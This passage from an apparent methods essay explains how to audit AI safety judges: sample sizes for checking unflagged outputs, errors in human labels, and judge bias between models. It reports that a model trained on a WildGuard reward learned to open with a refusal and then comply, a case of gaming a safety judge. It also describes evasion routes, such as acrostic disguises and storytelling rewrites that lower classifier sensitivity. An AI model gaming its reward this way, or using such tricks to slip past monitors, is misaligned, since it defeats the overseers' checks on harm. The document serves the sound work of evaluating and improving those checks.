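The audit can still fail to support a correct claim, though. Suppose the judge had caught 60 of 75 harmful outputs, so the true harm rate is 0.75% and the claim is correct. A sample of 750 would include at least one of the 15 missed outputs about two times in three. One find wouldn't refute the claim, but it would raise the upper bound on hidden harms to about 63, so the total could exceed 100. With a sample of about 1,200, the audit could find one harmful output and still support the claim. The developer should choose the sample size and the number of permitted finds in advance, because adding labels until the result looks good will certify too many models.

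These numbers apply only to the 10,000 outputs. A claim about the model's long-run harm rate must also allow for chance variation in the number of flags. If the 60 flags could reflect a long-run rate of up to 0.74%, the hidden share must be below 0.26%, which requires a clean sample of about 1,150. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time.

An audit of this kind in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) sharply lowered the estimate of one judge's sensitivity. Two judges, Granite and HarmBench's classifier, scored four million responses by a small Qwen model to adversarial prompts, and 500 of the responses were labelled by hand. Among harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, Granite caught 85%. But three of the 96 clearly labelled responses that both judges had passed were also harmful. If those 96 were typical of the roughly 3.8 million that both passed, both judges missed about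 119,000 harmful responses, and Granite's sensitivity was about 17%. Three cases are too few to make that figure reliable, and the 95% interval for the share of passed responses that are harmful runs from about 0.6% to 9%. Even at 0.6%, Granite would have missed about half of the harmful responses.

The Jev audit found a much lower share. About 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful, after weighting the sample to match the full set. The share was 13% among responses that Jev confidently rated safe but Qwen3Guard flagged. A developer can use a second judge this way to decide which responses to read most closely, but the responses that both judges pass still need to be randomly sampled because there are so many of them.

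### Validation outputs unlike the ones under evaluation

A great advantage of auditing unflagged outputs is that they come from the evaluation itself. Known harmful outputs used to test a judge usually come from elsewhere, and a judge's error rates often change from one set of outputs to another. The dispute over the Santa Clara antibody test concerned the same problem, and web-agent judges that did well on short task records did much worse on long ones.

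Style alone can change a judge's error rate. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator who saw only the rewritten versions gave them almost exactly the original labels. But the storytelling style lowered the sensitivity of HarmBench's classifier on the 50 harmful responses from 0.88 to 0.64. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.60 would score 0.64 or higher on a sample that size about one time in three. The storytelling style also lowered WildGuard's sensitivity by 0.10, but slightly raised Llama Guard 3's, from 0.96 to 0.98.

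Llama Guard 3 isn't reliable everywhere either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested it on 97 responses whose labels human raters agreed on. It caught every harmful response (probably 40 to 50 of the 97, judging by its kappa) and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. But on the public set that Lee and colleagues used, it labeled 11% of harmful responses safe with high confidence.

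Sensitivity varied most on the disguised Chinese prompts. Two of the 21 disguises were acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a hidden message. On these, all seven classifiers had sensitivities between 1% and 26%. Acrostics accounted for about a quarter of the harmful responses, and leaving them out would raise YuFeng-XGuard's sensitivity from 64% to at least 77%. So whether this classifier exceeds a tipping point of 0.74 depends on whether the evaluation includes acrostics.

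A judge may also apply the wrong definition of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered safety policies, such as one that treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. On one set of prompts in four languages, following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. They were roughly as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests they mostly relied on what they had learned in training. When asked for class "A" or "B" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often.

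A developer with an unusual policy should therefore distrust validation figures obtained under a conventional one. The Chinese study's policy is unusually broad. It counts a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe, so some of the classifiers' apparent misses may be disagreements about what is unsafe.

A judge can also miss harmful outputs by returning no verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, a safety filter often stopped the judge Fanar from assessing the cases that violated human rights. *RAG-Safety-Bench* received an empty label for 5% of responses and counted it as "false". Counting missing verdicts as safe lowers the judge's sensitivity, possibly on the worst outputs. The test on known harmful outputs should count missing verdicts the same way the evaluation does.

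### Human labels that err

Every figure so far was calculated as if the human label were correct. The annotators in the Jev audit shared written guidelines, but their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.21). Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings from another part of the study. That physician had labelled 88% of one set of answers unsafe, compared with 6% of an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

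When harm is rare, even a few labelling errors can make a judge's sensitivity look much lower than it is. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 random outputs, ten of them harmful, and the readers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About ten harmless outputs are then labelled harmful. A judge that catches nine of the ten real harms and passes all the harmless outputs appears to have caught nine of 20, so its measured sensitivity is 0.45 instead of 0.90. A second reader should therefore check every output that the first reader calls harmful, without knowing the judge's verdict.

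Misses by human readers have the opposite effect on the audit of unflagged outputs. If readers recognize only 80% of harms, 750 clean labels provide about as much evidence as 600 from readers who miss nothing, and the developer needs about 930 to make up the difference. Collecting more labels won't reveal harms that no reader recognizes, such as a subtly wrong dosage.

Audits also define harm differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply with the request, even if its instructions would never work. *Escaping Alignment* likewise counted partial or degraded harmful content. A judge designed to flag only usable instructions would miss some of those responses, so its sensitivity would look poor under either definition.

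### Judges that favour one model

Several mechanisms can produce the differential error that overturns a ranking.

The effect of manner is the best documented. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges, now outdated, which of two responses was safer. When the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the one with the apology. In a more realistic test, they added the apology to every response from one of two models. That model's win rate changed by more than two percentage points with nine of the judges, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo. With one judge, Command R, it instead fell by eight points. So a model that habitually apologizes before complying could look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the judge.

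Newer judges may have the same weakness. In one of the Jev study's experiments, the training reward came from WildGuard instead, and the model increasingly opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Among responses from late in training, the judge gpt-oss-120b flagged 310 that WildGuard had confidently passed. Most of them followed this pattern, and Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of the 310 as unsafe. No human checked these responses, so some of the disagreement could be due to errors by gpt-oss-120b.

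A judge's false alarms can also be concentrated on one model. GPT-5.4-nano labelled more medical answers unsafe than Claude Sonnet 5 did, by 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but only five for those from Grok 4.3. Two physicians agreed with Sonnet in all 46 of the disputed cases they could assess. If that pattern holds for the other disputed cases, GPT-5.4-nano greatly exaggerated how much less safe Gemini was than Grok.

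Third, a judge can miss an error because it shares the ignorance of the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used leading models to judge multiple-choice answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Nobody has shown that this carries over to judging harm, but it plausibly could, for example if a judge and a related model both believe that a dangerous mixture of chemicals is safe.

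The direction of the errors also varies between judges. In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A reader therefore can't infer the direction of the bias in a particular ranking from general knowledge about AI judges. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge-model pair separately, and a developer who wants to defend a ranking has little alternative.

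### What to report

A tipping-point report should let readers check the error rate at the tipping point against evidence. The entries below are invented. They continue the example with 60 flags and use the earlier validation set of 50 harmful outputs.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Fewer than 1% of outputs are harmful under the attached policy |
| Judge | Model, version, full instructions, flagging threshold; missing verdicts count as flags |
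| Evaluation | 10,000 outputs, one per prompt; 60 flags |
| Flags read by people | All 60; 45 harmful |
| Tipping sensitivity | 0.45, or 0.58 with sampling error |
| Known harmful outputs | 40 of 50 caught; 95% lower bound 0.68 |
| Source of those outputs | Earlier version of the same model, similar prompts; no role-play or coded text |
| Unflagged outputs read | 750 at random; none harmful |
| Human labels | Two readers without access to the judge's verdicts; their agreement, and how they settled disputes |
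| Fixed in advance | Limit, sample sizes, permitted finds, minimum believable sensitivity |

The lower bound on sensitivity, 0.68, is above the tipping point even after allowing for sampling error. The same validation result would not have been enough before anyone read the flags, when the cautious tipping point was 0.74. The clean audit separately supports the conclusion. Its upper bound on missed harms is 0.40%, which together with the 0.58% bound on flagged harms comes to just under 1%. Readers who think the earlier model's outputs were too different can rely on the audit alone. The validation set contained no coded text, so it doesn't measure how well the judge detects harm in such text.

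When the safety conclusion is a ranking of models, the rows for flags, known harmful outputs and unflagged outputs need separate entries for each model. The tipping point then becomes a ratio of the judge's sensitivities between models and a difference in its false positive rates.

A prior-based report on the same evaluation would instead give a probability. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every harm rate and every sensitivity as equally likely, then updates on the 45 confirmed flags and the 40 of 50 harmful outputs the judge caught in validation. The probability that the harm rate is 1% or more is then well under 1%. Another analyst doubts that the validation outputs resemble the new ones, so she sets them aside and assumes only that sensitivity is between 0.30 and 0.90. Her probability is more than a third. Both reports use the same flags and have the same tipping sensitivity of 0.45,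 but someone who saw only the two probabilities might not realize that the analysts disagree only about the judge's sensitivity.

The probability is still useful because someone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the chance of harm against the drawbacks of delay. A prior can also give partial weight to imperfect evidence, such as validation on a similar model, whereas a reader of the tipping point has to accept or reject that evidence informally. An analyst who reports a probability can print the tipping sensitivity beside it, along with the share of the prior below that value. For the second analyst, that share is the quarter of the range from 0.30 to 0.45, and readers can judge whether it seems too large.
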